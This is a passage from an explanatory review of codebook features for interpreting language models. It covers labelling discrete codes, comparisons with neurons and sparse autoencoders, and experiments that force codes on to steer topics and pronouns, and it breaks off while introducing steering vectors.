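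The decline with depth has a plausible cause. Tamkin and colleagues took pairs of three-digit openings that share a code and compared the true probabilities of the next digit after each one. They measured the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

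Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P/M)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for distributions with no outcome in common. If a 9 is certain after one opening, and a 9 and a 2 are equally likely after another, the JSD is 0.22. Openings that share a code had much more similar next-digit distributions than pairs picked at random. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network identifies the state in its early layers and forms a prediction in its later ones, and that it merges states that lead to the same prediction.

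The structure of the task supports this. If only one of a state's exits begins with 5, the digit after that 5 is certain. In a randomly wired machine like this one, about 60% of the 686 state-plus-digit situations should be of this kind, and they lead to only ten distinct predictions, one for each digit. Counting the remaining situations in the same way gives a little over 200 distinct predictions for the whole task. The fourth MLP codebook, with 247 active codes, had too few to distinguish all 786 situations but about as many as a perfect predictor would need.

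The two numbers could be close by coincidence, since nobody has matched the codes in the fourth block to predictions one by one. The merging was probably imperfect too, as more than a third of the model's generated transitions are invalid. Still, the comparison shows that an impure code can have a simple meaning. The digits that activate a code shared by six states look like a jumble, but if all six states lead to the same next digit, the code has a clear meaning that is visible only in the output.

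### Codes in models of ordinary text

Tamkin and colleagues examined the codes in their English children's-story and Wikipedia models, which used $k = 8$ on their attention heads. They found codes for spelling, types of words, events and whole topics.

| Model | Label | Passages where the code was active |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Months after a preposition | "in August", "in September", "on 7 December" |
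| Wikipedia | Names starting with B | Bahamas, Boulting, Bockscar |
| Wikipedia | Years in the 2000s | 2010, 2011, 2014 |
| Wikipedia | Square units | Square miles, square metres, square kilometres |
| Wikipedia | Evaluative words | "progressed well", "successfully teleported" |
| Children's stories | Fighting | "quarrel loudly", "fighting over the thread" |
| Children's stories | Negative emotions | Scared, nervous, fearful |
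| Children's stories | Fire | "fire", "lighters", "cans and bottles" |
| Children's stories | Finding something | "found a ball in the hut" |

The ICML 2024 version of the paper reports that codes can also control the gender of pronouns, so some codes evidently represent it.

All five Wikipedia codes in the table come from the second to the tenth of the 24 layers. Five examples are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the pattern expected from the synthetic model. If later codes in a language model also represent predictions, they will be harder to label from the words that activate them.

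### Codes that are hard to pin down

A code is often active near the word it seems to concern rather than on it. In "fighting over the thread", the code for fighting is active on "the". In a sentence about a girl who found a flower in the garden and showed it to her sister, the code for finding something is active on "showed", eight words after "found". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the model stores information on neighbouring tokens, but there may be a simpler explanation. A head's output mixes in information from earlier tokens, so its codes can describe that information and may have little to do with the current word. The examples in the table fit this explanation, since the code is always active on or after the relevant word, and heads in these models cannot attend to later tokens.

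Many concepts are also spread over several codes. To find codes tied to a topic, Tamkin and colleagues began with codes active on more than half of the tokens in some passage, then read further examples to remove those not really about the topic. They found 18 codes for video games in the Wikipedia model, 18 for football and 16 for fire in the children's-story model. Several heads may track the same topic, which would explain some of this repetition, but the 18 video-game codes sit on only four heads, so a single codebook can contain four or five of them. These codes may represent different aspects of the topic that the researchers did not need to label separately, or they may be near duplicates.

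Tamkin and colleagues consider a more troublesome possibility, that meaning lies in combinations of codes. Codes 1 and 2 together might mean happiness while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars, in which case no label for code 1 would be right. They think elaborate combinations are unlikely because the codebook picks each code by its own similarity to the activation, which leaves the network little room to form them. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. They propose counting which codes regularly appear together.

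The opposite problem, one code with several meanings, certainly occurs. The merged codes in the synthetic model are examples, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the language models have such codes too. They suggest larger codebooks but are not sure these would solve the problem.

A code is either active or inactive, so it can't show the degree of a concept on its own. The code for negative emotions is active on both "scared" and "nervous", but it can't mark one as more intense than the other. The network could use different codes for different intensities, or activate more codes on the same token or its neighbours. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern and point to the models' good predictions as a sign that the network handles degrees of intensity somehow, but they don't show how.

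Most codes in the one-layer models had a sensible interpretation, but many in the larger models did not. Tamkin and colleagues give no percentage for either. They hope that larger codebooks would help, and Stanford AI Lab's summary leaves open whether more human effort would make sense of these codes. The fixed value of $k$ may be partly responsible. Every head in the Wikipedia model uses eight codes for every token, or 3,072 per token across the network, even if it has nothing useful to add to a token such as a comma, so some of the codes are probably filler.

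### How the labels are made

Tamkin and colleagues label a code by reading the tokens that activate it and guessing what they have in common. Codes are either active or inactive, with no degrees in between, so any sample of those tokens will do.

The Codebook Features project's *Code Browser* is a web page where a visitor picks a layer, a head and a code, and sees up to 100 tokens that activate it. Each token appears with five tokens of text on either side, which the visitor can widen to ten. By default the page skips codes that are active on fewer than 100 tokens, which probably excludes most of a codebook, given how steeply code use falls off. The default width also matters, since a reader who saw only five tokens before "showed" would never see "found".

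The page also supports the reverse search, in which a visitor types a pattern, such as "he" or "she" or "they", and gets a list of matching codes with their precision and recall. Precision is the share of the code's active tokens that match the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern's matches on which the code is active. Suppose a code is active on 200 tokens, 190 of them names of months, in a text with 1,900 names of months. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 10%. The search lists codes with a precision above 90% by default, so it would list this code as a match for months despite the low recall. Such a code may respond to a narrower condition, as someone noticed with the Wikipedia code for months after a preposition.

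Reading examples helps in forming a hypothesis about what a code represents, but it is weak evidence that the hypothesis is right. The three names in the table fit both "names starting with B" and "capitalised words starting with B", and a reader would have to look at sentences that begin with "But" to choose between them. Tamkin and colleagues do not report having a second person label the same codes, or having anyone use a label to predict where a code would be active in new text. The web page shows codes that the team picked because they were interpretable, so it is evidence that such codes exist but little evidence of how common they are.

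Labeling a code by the inputs that activate it also doesn't show what the code does. Later layers might not use a code that is reliably active on years, or might use it for something else. Testing this requires an intervention, and Tamkin and colleagues ran several, forcing codes on and observing how the output changed.

Another obstacle is the number of codes to read. The Wikipedia model has 3.84 million attention codes, and at a minute each, one person would need about 32 working years to read them all, though many may be dead. Automated labelling is the obvious remedy, and Tamkin and colleagues expected discrete codes to make it easier. Some later work has moved in this direction with different codebook architectures. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used a language model to judge whether its codes were coherent, alongside a study with human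 participants. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses a codebook to find concepts at a scale where clustering takes a lot of compute. However, *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) found that the codes in a system that learned to play a game were inconsistent and of little help in separating concepts.

No one appears to have published a replication of the catalogue of codes in the Wikipedia and children's-story models, or labelled those codes automatically. Nor does anyone seem to have traced a circuit, meaning a chain of codes in successive layers that together carry out a computation. Tamkin and colleagues expected circuits to be easier to trace with codes than with neurons, because a researcher can count how often one code follows another. The synthetic model would be a natural place to start,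 since such counts could show whether the codes for states beginning with 5 feed the codes for 51, 52 and 53.

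## Are codes easier to interpret than neurons, clusters or sparse-autoencoder features?

Retraining a model with codebooks is worthwhile for interpretation only if codes are easier to interpret than the units researchers can get from the original model. Every network already has neurons, and researchers can compute clusters and sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features without changing the model. Tamkin and colleagues compared codes with neurons in experiments, but their 2023 comparison with SAE features was only an argument, and SAEs have changed since then.

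### Codes against neurons

A code is either active or inactive on a token, while a neuron outputs a number, so comparing them requires a threshold for the neuron. In the synthetic TokFSM model, Tamkin and colleagues treated each state code as a detector for its state and measured its recall. They then found the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

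For example, suppose that state 40 occurs 1,000 times in a text, and that its code is active on 900 of those occurrences and on 27 other tokens. The code's recall is 90% and its precision is 97.1%. A neuron that exceeds its threshold on 900 of the 1,000 occurrences and on 377 other tokens has the same recall but a precision of 70.5%. The neuron's activation is still strong evidence of state 40, since only about one token in 200 completes a given state. But a reader who took every activation to mean state 40 would be wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 3% for the code.

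Ordinary text has no list of true features, so the team used hand-written search patterns instead. They collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a pattern for each, such as a 2 followed by three more digits. They treated the pattern's matches as the correct answers and again compared each code with the best neuron at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher.

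Tamkin and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this test. The patterns are incomplete (the one for countries covers only some countries and spellings), which probably makes both codes and neurons look less precise than they are. The patterns also favour the codes, because the team wrote them for codes it had already judged interpretable. They argue that searching exhaustively for the best neuron reduces this bias, but they describe the search as covering 410 million neurons, which is the model's parameter count. With the usual fourfold expansion, its MLP blocks have about 98,000 neurons.

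A fairer test would use a list of features chosen before anyone looked at the codes. The TokFSM experiment comes close because its 100 states were fixed in advance, so its result is the more trustworthy of the two.

Neurons are also a weak baseline. If a network stores its features in superposition, any method that learns its own directions should give more interpretable units than single neurons. The experiments are good evidence that codebooks learn such directions, but they don't show that restricting each code to on or off helps. Testing that would require comparing codes with other learned directions, such as SAE features.

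### Points and directions

As a formula, with a constant term left out, an SAE's weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$ is

$$\hat a = \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad z_i \geq 0$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a weighted sum of feature vectors, where the weight $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A codebook's output is the same kind of sum, but each weight is either 0 or 1. Tamkin and colleagues call the SAE approach features-as-directions and their own approach features-as-points, and they argue that variable strengths make features harder to interpret.

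They worry that weak activations can contain hidden information. The SAEs of 2023 used a penalty on total activation strength, which pushes most activations towards zero but can leave many small ones. Someone who labels a feature from its strongest examples would miss whatever the small activations contribute. An inactive code contributes nothing, so it can't carry hidden information.

The objection about weak activations was reasonable for the SAEs of the time, but it doesn't apply to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE zeroes all but the $k$ largest strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every strength below a learned threshold. A TopK SAE also has to add up only $k$ directions, which was one of the efficiency advantages that Tamkin and colleagues claimed for codebooks.

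Codebooks also add weakly matching codes at full length. In the four-code example, setting $k = 3$ brings in the code $(0, 1)$ at full length, although its cosine with the activation is only 0.32. A list of the tokens that activate a code therefore mixes close and poor matches, and the code's output is the same for both. A TopK SAE would usually give the poor match a low strength.

Tamkin and colleagues also worry that one direction can represent several features. Suppose a feature has strength $x$, and a later layer computes the scores $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$ and acts on the largest.

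| Strength $x$ | $x$ | $2x-1$ | $5x-7$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | First |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Second |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Third |

When low, medium and high strengths of a direction have three different effects, a single label for that direction is wrong. This objection also applies to newer SAEs, because their features still vary in strength. But a code that is only on or off can also have several meanings. In the deeper layers of the TokFSM model, "on" could mean any one of several states. Having one bit limits how much a code can signal on a given token, but many unrelated situations can still switch it on.

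The argument for giving features a strength is most convincing for graded properties such as sentiment. Tamkin and colleagues reply that a strength is ambiguous. A strength of 0.52 on a negative-emotion feature could mean that the emotion is mild or that the network is uncertain whether it is present.

As they suggest, a codebook with cosine lookup could use different codes for different degrees. Suppose the first entry of an activation grows with negative emotion and the second stays at 1, so "nervous" gives $(1, 1)$ and "terrified" gives $(3, 1)$. These vectors point in different directions, so a codebook with a code near each would tell them apart. The reader would still have to notice that the two codes belong to one scale, which an SAE could show with a single feature. The examples in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* suggest that codebooks sometimes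 split a scale this way. In its movie-review model, one code groups faint praise ("fine", "decent", "enjoyed") and another groups strong praise ("outstanding", "magnificent").

### Each design assumes a geometry

Whether points or directions work better depends on how a network arranges its concepts, which may vary from concept to concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design assumes something about this arrangement. In its analysis, a feature can represent exactly one concept only if its receptive field, the set of activations on which it is active, can match the region that the concept occupies.

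In ReLU SAEs (the standard type) and JumpReLU SAEs, each feature's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if it is among the $k$ strongest, so its receptive field depends on the other features and is made up of pyramids with their tips at the origin. This suits concepts that differ in angle, but because $k$ is the same for every input, the design also assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

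Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that real concepts break both assumptions. Some concepts depend on a vector's length. The days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth may need only one. In the paper's experiments, which range from toy data to real models' activations, SAEs missed the concepts that didn't fit their assumptions.

Their reasoning extends to codebooks, as in the last two rows of this table.

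| Design | Where a feature or code is active | Concepts that it suits | Concepts that it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs | One side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary, in any number of dimensions | Those that need a curved boundary |
| TopK SAE | Pyramids from the origin | Separable by angle, all with equal dimensions | A mix of simple and complex ones |
| Codebook with cosine lookup | Pyramids from the origin | Separable by angle, all needing the same number of codes | A mix of simple and complex ones, and fine gradations |
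| Codebook with distance lookup, $k = 1$ | A cell around the code | Compact clusters | Those that combine freely |

Codebook features resemble a TopK SAE without the activation strengths, and share its fixed $k$. A codebook with $k = 1$, which allows one code per token, also has difficulty with tokens that have many properties at once. An SAE can record ten independent yes-or-no properties with ten features, but this codebook needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ codes, one for every combination. Days of the week are easier because each day can have its own code, though a reader would have to compare the code vectors to discover that the days form a circle.

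### Codebooks on finished models

A codebook can be trained to explain a model without being part of it. CLVQ-VAE, the method in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, leaves the model frozen and trains a codebook to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. An encoder slightly adjusts each earlier activation, a lookup replaces it with one of 400 codes, and a six-layer transformer decoder tries to output the later activations. Because the residual stream carries the same information through many layers, a codebook that spans several layers should avoid learning it again at each one.

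The researchers tested the method on sentiment in movie reviews, toxicity in online comments and the topics of news stories. They used two older transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned as classifiers for these tasks, and two text-generating models, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. The codebook linked layers 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa, 28 and 32 in LLaMA, and 32 and 36 in Qwen.

The decoder also receives the earlier layer's activations without quantization. The researchers intended this input to supply low-level detail so that the codes could represent broader concepts. But the codes then don't hold all the information the decoder uses, so we can learn little about their contents from how accurately it predicts the later layer. Without this input, the codes became more alike in 8 of 9 settings and did worse on the removal test described next in 7 of 9.

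The test measures how much a classification depends on a concept. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from a vector $x$ that represents the whole sentence. They found the word that mattered most to the model's prediction, looked up its code $z$, and removed that direction from $x$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x\cdot z}{\|z\|^2}\,z$$

If $x = (3, 1)$ and $z = (1, 0)$, the result is $x' = (0, 1)$. The probe then classifies $x'$ without retraining, and a larger fall in accuracy counts as better. CLVQ-VAE produced the lowest accuracy in 5 of 12 settings, clustering in 3, a codebook trained on a single layer in 2, and two kinds of SAE in 1 each. The table gives the probe's accuracy on movie reviews, in percent.

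| Direction removed | RoBERTa | BERT | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 82.5 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| Random direction | 81.9 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| CLVQ-VAE code | 5.9 | 53.1 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| A different code in use | 62.0 | 77.6 | Not reported | 70.6 |
| Single-layer code | 6.3 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 61.4 |
| Cluster centre | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.4 |
| Ten features of a cross-layer SAE | 43.6 | 46.6 | 90.9 | 87.3 |

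RoBERTa's 5.9% probe accuracy, the most dramatic number, is hard to interpret. With two classes, a probe with no information about the label would be right about half the time, but reversing this probe's answers would make it right 94% of the time. The sentiment information therefore survived the removal of the code. Removing the code probably shifted the sentence vectors to where the probe, which was trained on unaltered vectors, gives the opposite answer.

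To check whether removing any learned code would do as much damage, the researchers removed codes that other words had selected. Removing a word's own code did more damage in 8 of 9 settings, which is good evidence that the codes are at least partly specific. But removing another word's code sometimes did a lot of damage too. On news topics, it cut the RoBERTa probe's accuracy from 73% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The codes in that codebook had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so removing any of them takes away much of what the sentence vectors have in common.

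This also makes the comparison with SAEs less fair than it looks. With $k = 1$, a code stands in for a whole activation, as a cluster centre does, but an SAE feature represents only part of one. Removing a few SAE features should therefore do less damage, however well each one matches a concept. On LLaMA, removing a code or a cluster centre lowered accuracy and removing ten SAE features had no effect, which fits this explanation. The researchers instead attribute the difference to SAEs splitting concepts over many features. They also tested an SAE that keeps only its 32 strongest features, which changed accuracy by less than two points in five of six settings, so hard sparsity didn't help SAEs on this test.

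The human study is more direct evidence about readability. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 movie-review sentences, but not the sentences, and guessed the model's prediction. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's word clouds and 54% of the time with those from clustering, and they agreed with one another more when using CLVQ-VAE's. The study compared CLVQ-VAE only with clustering, not with SAE features or neurons. Its sample is also smaller than 266 guesses per method would normally provide, because all the guesses are about the same 19 sentences. The gap in accuracy amounts to between four and five sentences.

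Four language models also rated how well each method's concepts supported the model's prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. All four averages are below 2, the rating for a partial connection, even though the instructions encouraged the judges to be flexible. The 66.7% reported for CLVQ-VAE in the paper's summary is the share of method-against-method comparisons in which it had the higher average, and doesn't measure the size of the lead. The judges agreed closely on toxicity but hardly at all on news topics.

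*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses a simpler design, VQLC, whose decoder receives only the codes. It trains a codebook of about 400 codes on the last layer of a frozen model and describes each code by the words assigned to it. On news stories, the codes corresponded to groups such as baseball players, English football clubs and clinical drugs. The concepts are similar in quality to those from clustering, as expected, because a codebook that assigns one code per token and updates by moving averages is close to k-means.

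VQLC's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. On 500,000 tokens it needed 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for k-means, though it took about nine minutes instead of seven. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of tokens, needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that. A removal test measured the change in the model's confidence. VQLC had the largest effect in 6 of the 9 settings in the main results, but in three of those six it beat hierarchical clustering by 0.004 or less. Three language-model judges ranked its concepts best in 8 of 12 settings.

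The researchers also compared VQLC with a pretrained SAE. Removing VQLC's concepts changed the model's confidence more than removing the SAE's did on all three datasets (by 0.30 versus 0.06 on movie reviews, for example). They kept only the SAE's strongest feature for each token, which discards most of the SAE's description of that token. They call the comparison complementary and don't treat the SAE as a baseline.

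Both methods can sort activations into readable groups, but codebook features are meant to do more. Neither method places its codes inside the running model or describes a token with several codes at once. There is little basis for ranking codebook features against the features of a modern SAE, because no one appears to have labelled both on the same base model by the same procedure.

### Contrary evidence from a game

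Eaton and colleagues directly tested whether vector quantization makes a network interpretable. They used model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to choose actions. Their agent played Crafter, a survival game that researchers use to test such agents. The codes were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique, and quantization did little to separate concepts. Eaton and colleagues consider consistency, uniqueness and separation of concepts all necessary for interpretability, and suggest that vector quantization may be fundamentally insufficient for it.

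Their general point applies to language models, because training rewards a code for helping the network predict or reconstruct something, not for having a single meaning. The results include the merged states in the TokFSM model and the codes in that model for which Tamkin and colleagues could find no pattern.

The problem may be less severe in language models. Text comes as discrete tokens and is full of categories that people already have names for, such as months or football clubs, while a game agent's internal representation may have few. Codebook features also start from a pretrained transformer and give each attention head its own codebook. The state codes for the 100-state machine had 97.1% precision, so a codebook can be consistent when the data contain clear categories. But a game agent and a 100-state machine are both very different from a language model trained on Wikipedia, so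 we can't infer from either result how consistent that model's codes are.

A direct test would be to train codebooks on the same language model several times with different random seeds and check whether the same codes appear. For SAEs, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that training on the same data with different random seeds produces different features.

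## What happens when a code is forced on?

To test whether later layers use the codes, Tamkin and colleagues changed which code was active and observed how the output changed. They did this first in the synthetic TokFSM transformer, where they knew what the new output should be, and then in their two models of English text, where they had to rely on word counts.

### Swapping one state for another

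Suppose the TokFSM model has just read the 0 of state 40. The model uses $k = 1$, so each codebook passes on a single code, which in the later MLP blocks is usually a state code. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with the codes for a different state, say 59, and recomputed the rest of the network. If later layers use the codes to identify the state, the model should predict the digits that follow 59, although the text still reads 40. Atticus Geiger and colleagues call a very similar experiment an interchange intervention.

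The measure of success was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-digit distribution and the distribution for the new state, averaged over 500 random state transitions. Tamkin and colleagues rescaled it so that the difference before any swap is 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{JSD}(P_{\text{after swap}},\ P_{\text{new state}})}{\text{JSD}(P_{\text{no swap}},\ P_{\text{new state}})}$$

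A score of 0 is a perfect match with the new state. The scale is not linear. Suppose the old state leads to a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, and the new state leads to a 3 or a 4 with equal probability. A swap that moves half the probability to the new digits scores 0.31, and one that moves 90% scores 0.05.

Swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the model's output distribution almost entirely to that of the new state. The effect was even stronger for state-plus-digit codes, which are swapped on the digit after the state, where the model predicts the next digit. Swapping the code in only one MLP block, or the codes on all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that state information is mainly spread across several MLP blocks.

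Changing a single early block doesn't change everything after it, as it would if each block simply passed on the state that the previous block had identified. The later blocks therefore probably work out the state at least partly for themselves, from the digits and the attention outputs still in the residual stream. The stream also keeps the contributions of the unchanged blocks, which still correspond to state 40.

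The weak effect of the heads is more surprising, because only a head can move information about the 4 to the position of the 0. This may be because the embedding of the current digit reaches the stream without passing through a codebook. Giving the heads their codes for 59 may bring in a 5, but the embedding still marks the current digit as 0, and a 5 followed by a 0 is state 50. The heads may therefore still be important, supplying the information that the MLP blocks use to identify the state.

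This is the cleanest causal evidence for codebook features. The researchers knew the correct answer in advance, and a codebook with $k = 1$ normally outputs a single code, so each swapped codebook passed on an output that later layers had received in training. But the score depends only on the next digit, so it can't distinguish two states that lead to the same prediction. Some codes in the deeper blocks cover several such states, and swapping in one of these codes could score well without putting the network in a particular state.

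### Forcing a topic

Ordinary text has no state to swap, so Tamkin and colleagues tried to change what the model writes about. In the models with $k = 8$ on the attention heads, they forced on the groups of topic codes they had already picked out by hand.

To steer the model, they gave it a prompt and activated the topic codes on every token of the prompt, then on every token that the model generated. The prompt could be as little as the token that marks the start of a text. They tried two ways of activating a code:

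- In the first, the topic code replaces the least similar of the head's eight chosen codes. If a head has several topic codes, they replace that many of its weakest matches.
- In the second, eight copies of the topic code replace all eight chosen codes. If a head has several topic codes, the researchers pick one at random.

In the earlier four-code example with $k = 2$, the activation $(3, 1)$ selects $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If $(0, 1)$ is the topic code, replacing the weaker match gives $(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)$, which still depends partly on the activation. Replacing both gives $(0, 2)$ for every activation. A head with all its codes replaced therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token and no longer passes on any information about the text.

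The table gives the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic. Tamkin and colleagues report the second method only for the Wikipedia model.

| Model and topic | Topic codes | No steering | Weakest codes replaced | All eight codes replaced | Heads with all codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: video games | 18 | 2.5% | 55% | 75% | 4 |
| Wikipedia: football | 18 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 8 |
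| Wikipedia: movies | 12 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% | 5 |
| Wikipedia: songs | 17 | 20% | 32.5% | 85% | 11 |
| Stories: dragons | 8 | 2.5% | 65% | – | – |
| Stories: slides | 12 | 2.5% | 95% | – | – |
| Stories: friends | 9 | 42.5% | 75% | – | – |
| Stories: flowers | 8 | 0% | 90% | – | – |
| Stories: fire | 16 | 2.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Stories: babies | 15 | 0% | 90% | – | – |
| Stories: princesses | 14 | 40% | 87.5% | – | – |

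Small interventions had large effects. Changing 18 of the Wikipedia model's 3,072 active codes (0.6%) raised mentions of video games from 2.5% to 55%. Replacing every code on four of its 384 heads raised them to 75%.

The milder method worked much better on children's stories than on Wikipedia. The children's story model has only one layer, so the forced codes make up a far larger part of what its attention heads contribute, and no later layers can dilute them. A slide or a flower is also easy to work into a children's story.

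The weakest results in the table are uncertain because the samples may be small. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many texts they generated, but every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which fits 40 texts per condition. If so, replacing the weakest codes raised song texts from 8 to 13 out of 40 and movie texts from 11 to 17, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The rise for video games, from 1 text to 22, is too large to be chance, as are all the results from replacing all eight codes.

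The model often fitted the codes' topic to the prompt. Without steering, it continued "The war was fought" with an account of Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With the video-game codes on, the war became the subject of a game that critics praised. With the song codes on, a team that had won a Grand Prix in the unsteered text won a Grammy instead. Tamkin and colleagues note that although the codes were on from the first token, the topic often appeared only many words later, where it made sense in context.

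The late appearance suggests that a topic code makes a subject more likely without determining the next word. It doesn't show that the model uses the code as information about the subject. If the dragon codes only slightly raised the probability of the word "dragon" at every position, the word would still first appear where a noun was grammatical and an animal fit the story. This simpler explanation is most plausible for the one-layer model, whose attention codes affect the output with little processing in between.

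The experiment also forces on each group of codes together. Even if the 18 football codes make the model write about football, some of them may contribute nothing, so their individual labels remain untested. Forcing one code at a time would show which ones matter. Forcing randomly chosen codes on the same heads would show how much of the change in the text comes simply from disturbing those heads. Tamkin and colleagues report neither test.

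### Eight copies of one code

The method with the highest scores also gives the later layers a kind of input they never received in training. A codebook always chooses eight different codes, so those layers learned to work with sums of eight different vectors. This method instead sends them one vector multiplied by eight.

The output vector is probably also longer than usual. Eight mutually perpendicular unit vectors have a sum of length $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$, whereas eight copies of one unit vector have a sum of length 8. Real codes chosen for the same activation are likely to point in broadly similar directions, which makes the gap smaller. If each pair had a cosine of 0.5, their sum would have length 6, and the sum of eight copies would be a third longer.

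The 75% to 95% in the Wikipedia model shows that a strong enough push along a topic code's direction brings up the topic. It is weaker evidence about what the code does in normal use, when it is one of eight codes. The milder method is closer to normal use, although it still puts a code where the head did not choose it. Even this method changes a lot when several topic codes are on one head. The 18 video-game codes, for example, replace on average more than half of the codes on each of their four heads.

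Keeping a code on for every token is also less strange for topic codes than for most others, because Tamkin and colleagues chose topic codes that naturally stay active through much of a passage. The Wikipedia code for months that follow a preposition is normally active on only a few scattered words, so holding it on for a whole text would be very different from anything in training. The topic results are therefore weak evidence about whether narrower codes can steer a model.

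### What counted as success

Tamkin and colleagues counted a text as about a topic if it contained a word from a short list for that topic. The list for video games had only the word "game". The list for songs had "song", "music" and "mtv", and the list for football had eight entries, including "goal", "player" and "league".

Lists like these confuse neighbouring topics. A football match report would usually contain "game", so it would count as a text about video games, and a video game description that mentions the "player" would count as football. Since the researchers score each group of codes only on its own topic, we can't tell whether the football codes also raised the video-game score. Scoring every group on every topic would show how specific the steering is.

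The published patterns also don't mark where words begin and end. If the team used them as printed, "media" on the movie list would match "immediately", and "king" on the princess list would match "looking" and "talking". That might partly explain why 27.5% of unsteered Wikipedia texts counted as movie texts and 40% of unsteered stories counted as princess stories. Such accidental matches raise the scores with and without steering, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

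A bigger concern is that one matching word was enough for a story to count as a success. In a published example of steering towards fire, a boy feels like a fireman, his mother makes him soup and gives him medicine, and later he worries that the fire will be gone. This story counts as a success, and the fire codes clearly had an effect, but few readers would say it is about fire.

Nobody scored the quality of the steered text. Tamkin and colleagues write that the children's-story model's generations "are often incoherent", though they add that the topics are mostly introduced grammatically. In one steered story, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world and asks its mother for help. The unsteered example, about a girl who buys apples with her mother, makes sense throughout. The model is very small, which may explain part of the incoherence, and one unsteered example is too few to tell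 how much the forced codes add.

A high rate of topic mentions can be misleading without a quality score, because a model that only repeated "football" would score 100%. Replacing all eight codes raised the rate in every Wikipedia topic, but it is also the method most likely to damage the text, since it removes the ordinary output of several heads. Measuring text quality at each step from one copy of a code to eight would help, but the team tried only one and eight.

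Later research on steering measures this loss of quality. Anthropic steered a model with 29 features in turn and ran two tests of capabilities and two of social bias on each steered version. Within a certain range, steering left the capabilities intact, but beyond some point they declined, sometimes until the model was unusable. Researchers have also begun to compare steering methods on common benchmarks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this for several methods, including prompting and sparse autoencoders. The codebook experiments came before these tests and were not compared with a rival method, so they show that forcing a code can work, but not how well it works for a given loss of quality.

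### Pronouns

The 2023 version of the paper covers only steering by topic and leaves sentiment, style and logical flow to future work. In the 2024 version, Tamkin and colleagues report that activating codes can also steer the gender of the pronouns the model generates.

Pronouns avoid some of the problems with topics. English has few gendered pronouns, so a short list ("he", "she", "him", "her" and a few others) misses almost none of them and rarely matches by accident. Pronouns also make it easier to see when steering overrides the context. A model can mention a dragon wherever one fits, but after it introduces a girl named Lily, the context strongly favors "she". If forcing a code makes the model write "he", the code has overridden that context, and the sentence is probably worse.

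Ideally, forcing a code would therefore change the pronoun where the text leaves the gender open, as in "The doctor said that", but not where the text has already settled it. Changing the pronoun in the second case shows a strong effect on the output, but it also makes the output inconsistent with the earlier text. The overall share of "he" and "she" does not distinguish the two cases.

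## How does forcing codes compare with adding a steering vector?

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model generates text, usually in the residual stream after one chosen layer. It needs no codebook, so it works on a model as it comes. The researcher collects texts that show the wanted concept and texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, and averages the activations at the chosen layer. If $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the two averages, the vector $v$ and its use are

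$$v = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. If the averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 5)$, their difference is $(3, -4)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.6, -0.8)$. With $\alpha = 2$, the activation $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2.2, -0.6)$.

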